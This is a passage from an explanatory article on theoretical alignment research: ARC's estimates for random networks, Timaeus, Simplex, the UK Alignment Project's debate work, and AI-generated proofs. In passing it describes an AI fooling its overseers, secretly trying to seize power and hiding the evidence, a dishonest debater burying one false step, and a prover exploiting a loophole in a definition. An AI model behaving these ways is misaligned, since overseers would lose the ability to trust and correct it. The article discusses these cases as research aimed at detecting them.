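ARC compares its result, a method for random networks, to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. If both steps worked, developers could accurately estimate, at every point in training, how often a network would do harm.

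Cumulant propagation assumes that simple statistics matter most, but training can make a complicated relationship among many units more important than any simple one, so the method does not provide the inductive step. ARC hopes to supply additional advice about which relationships to track. Winer writes that ARC has no good way to encode such structure and does not fully understand any non-trivial example. He adds that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

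The AlgZoo models are tiny networks that ARC trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One of them has 432 weights, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small. Christiano said in 2026 that explaining these models would be a huge milestone, and that neither ARC nor other interpretability researchers could yet do it to ARC's standard. A person may roughly describe how such a network finds the answer, but ARC wants an explanation precise enough to predict how often the network gets the answer wrong.

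Cryptography gives a reason to watch a network during training instead of examining it afterwards. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would show. If a network's weights could hide its workings equally well, analyzing them after training would not help, but an observer who had recorded each change during training might still know how the network works.

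Two later parts of the plan are not yet precisely defined. One is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons, such as camera footage that shows a diamond only because a thief has put up a screen. Winer says nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined conjecture. The other is what the AI should be aligned to, which requires a mathematical function that scores outcomes. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and thinks few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider alignment problem well enough to work on it.

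Winer does report progress on the question of real data. ARC accepts that it will have to sample the outside world, because nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people will ask a chatbot for help with homework. He justifies this by arguing that training has optimised the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world that way. ARC can therefore learn about users from examples and still refuse to trust examples of the AI's own behaviour.

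The ELK question is now only a later stage of ARC's plan. ARC's new tools would estimate the probability of something observable, such as investigators finding evidence of a disaster. If an AI secretly started trying to seize power, that estimate should rise even though nobody had asked about the AI's intentions. But the estimate would not rise if the AI could hide the evidence forever. Christiano acknowledges that ARC will then have to return to the problem of referring to the diamond itself, not just to what people would observe, and says his ideas about this are far from complete.

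Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in August 2026. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. If it does fail, ARC's researchers should have a clearer record of what went wrong than MIRI had in 2020, including which networks their methods failed on and by how much.

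His return gives ARC another experienced researcher, and he expects it to grow quickly. So far, ARC has not become large, even with better feedback and more separable problems. Wu and colleagues' paper has six authors, including Christiano. The contest reached many more people but did not give them supervisors or salaries.

### Timaeus and Simplex

Two other organisations each started with an established mathematical theory and looked for ways to test it on neural networks. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to explain how complicated models learn from data. Simplex uses computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what information a system must store to predict a sequence.

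Singular learning theory measures how many settings of a network's weights near a solution work almost as well as the solution itself. In a network with one weight, w, and a best setting of w = 0, an error of w² stays below 0.0001 for any w between −0.01 and 0.01. An error of w⁴ stays below 0.0001 between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. The theory summarises this with a number, λ, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A smaller λ means more nearby settings work almost as well and, in the theory's terms, that the solution is simpler.

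An idealised learner with n examples prefers the solution with the smallest value of approximately

n × (average error) + λ × log n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude solution has an average error of 0.50 and λ = 5, while a precise one has an error of 0.49 and λ = 15. The learner uses the crude solution until it has processed about 9,100 examples, then switches to the precise one. Singular learning theory therefore suggests that learning may happen in distinct stages, each marked by a change in λ.

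Timaeus researchers estimate λ by making small changes to a network's weights and measuring the effect on its error. They have tracked λ while small language models trained and compared its changes with the appearance of known mechanisms such as induction heads. A theorist can now predict that a new ability will change λ and see within days whether it did. However, the formula describes an idealised learner, not the training method engineers use. A change in λ also shows only that something happened, so the researchers still need other interpretability tools to find out what.

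Simplex's theory predicts what a network should represent. For example, a machine might have two hidden states, A and B. It prints 0 with 80% probability in state A and 20% in state B, and after each symbol it has a 10% chance of switching states. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees a 0 should be 80% confident that the machine was in A, and 74% confident that it is in A now. After a second 0, the observer should be 92% confident that the machine was in A when it printed that symbol. To predict well, a network has to track something equivalent to these beliefs, even though its training rewards only the right next symbol.

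If a machine has three hidden states, each possible belief about its current state is a point in a triangle, and for some machines these points form an intricate repeating pattern. In 2024 Adam Shai, one of Simplex's founders, and his colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of such a machine and looked for a linear map from the transformer's internal activity to the triangle. The pattern they recovered closely matched the one they had calculated in advance. Hardly anyone would have guessed that shape without the theory, so this was a demanding test.

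The researchers could run the test because they had built the machine and knew its hidden states. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. The information a network needs for prediction is also distinct from an AI's goals. Simplex still studies the part of the original question about beliefs, but the part about goals remains largely untouched. Timaeus still studies how training shapes a network, but it has not yet shown that researchers can use λ to tell whether a large model has learned the values its developers intended.

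Experiments have made both theories easier to learn, test and publish, but both organisations are still small. The September 2025 survey counted ten full-time equivalents across the two and classified both as interpretability. If theories move to another category once they gain experiments, conceptual research will always appear to have no experiments.

### Theory problems with money attached

The UK AI Security Institute instead tried to bring problems to theorists who already had jobs. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with about £15 million from the government and its partners. The project publishes open problems grouped by discipline, including complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, and pays researchers to work on them. Academics can find questions in their own subject, written in familiar terms. The fund also supports existing alignment groups,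 and Wu and colleagues acknowledge its support for their work on random networks.

Debate shows how an alignment problem can be translated into complexity theory. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge who could not settle the question alone. A dishonest system might break a false claim into a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Its honest opponent may be able to determine that the claim is false but not which step is wrong, and a judge who checks one step at random has only a 0.1% chance of finding it. Complexity theorists can treat the AI systems and the judge as algorithms with limited computing power, and ask which debate rules would let the honest side win.

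Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and two colleagues proposed such rules in 2025. They proved that honesty can succeed if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors about individual steps do not change the conclusion. A mathematician can try to weaken this condition without any view on the future of AI. But no proof can establish that the arguments people care about are stable, or that a human judge resembles the algorithm in the theorem. The work addresses the original question only if somebody also tests these assumptions.

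The Alignment Project lets academics stay in posts where they train doctoral students, and its government grants make a problem easier to justify to a department. Agent foundations mostly lacked both advantages. But someone has to write the problems first. ARC could add anomaly detection to such a list today only by asking for a definition, and a definition is much harder to assess than a proof.

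### When proofs become cheap

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a well-known open problem about the limits of quantum computers that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed about seventeen years earlier. The conjecture concerns formulas that combine many yes-or-no inputs and always give a result between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, if such a formula is fairly simple and its result varies noticeably, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on the result. This implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

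The startup's AI system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean had verified the proof and human experts had understood it. Theorists who can state a problem this exactly may no longer have to wait years for someone with the right skills to solve it.

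Aaronson has also worked on alignment theory, and in 2025 he and a co-author studied wide random networks in connection with ARC's idea that a surprising regularity in a computation always has an explanation. Proofs that take little effort to produce would help ARC's plans wherever it has an exact statement to prove, such as how its error grows with the number of layers, which Wu and colleagues could only conjecture. AI is already doing some of this work. Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's code, and an AI model found the gap in Critch's theorem about cooperating programs, according to Levine's survey.

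The quantum conjecture also shows what people had to give AI provers. Aaronson and Ambainis had decided which property of a formula mattered, defined "influence" and explained why an answer would be important. The system then proved the statement exactly as they had posed it, so the proof clearly answered the original question. In alignment, the statement itself is usually in doubt. An AI prover could have proved much of ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle at once by writing the answer into the explanation. It could not prove the current version, because "mechanistic" still has no definition.

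Such a useless proof would still be valuable feedback. Somebody at ARC had to notice the loophole, but a prover that searches for the easiest way to satisfy a definition might find the next one overnight. Agent foundations researchers have always had to search by hand for cases where a proposed definition gives an absurd answer, like the agent that takes $5 when it could have $10. They could use provers to look for these cases too.

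This could also let mentors take on more students. In the earlier example, checking draft definitions limited a mentor with six hours a week to one and a half students. If AI derived most of the consequences and each student's draft took the mentor only one hour, the mentor could take six students. The mentor would spend that hour deciding whether a strange consequence is fatal and whether the definition describes anything that matters.

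Easy access to AI proofs could also make it harder to become a mentor. Theorists have traditionally learned their subject by proving small results chosen by a supervisor, and AI can now do many of those exercises. A contest entrant can reach the top ten with AI-written code and some patterns that nobody can explain. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, but it was unsure whether it would learn anything general from entries written mostly by the models. If newcomers stop doing the exercises, they will need another way to develop the judgement to choose a definition.
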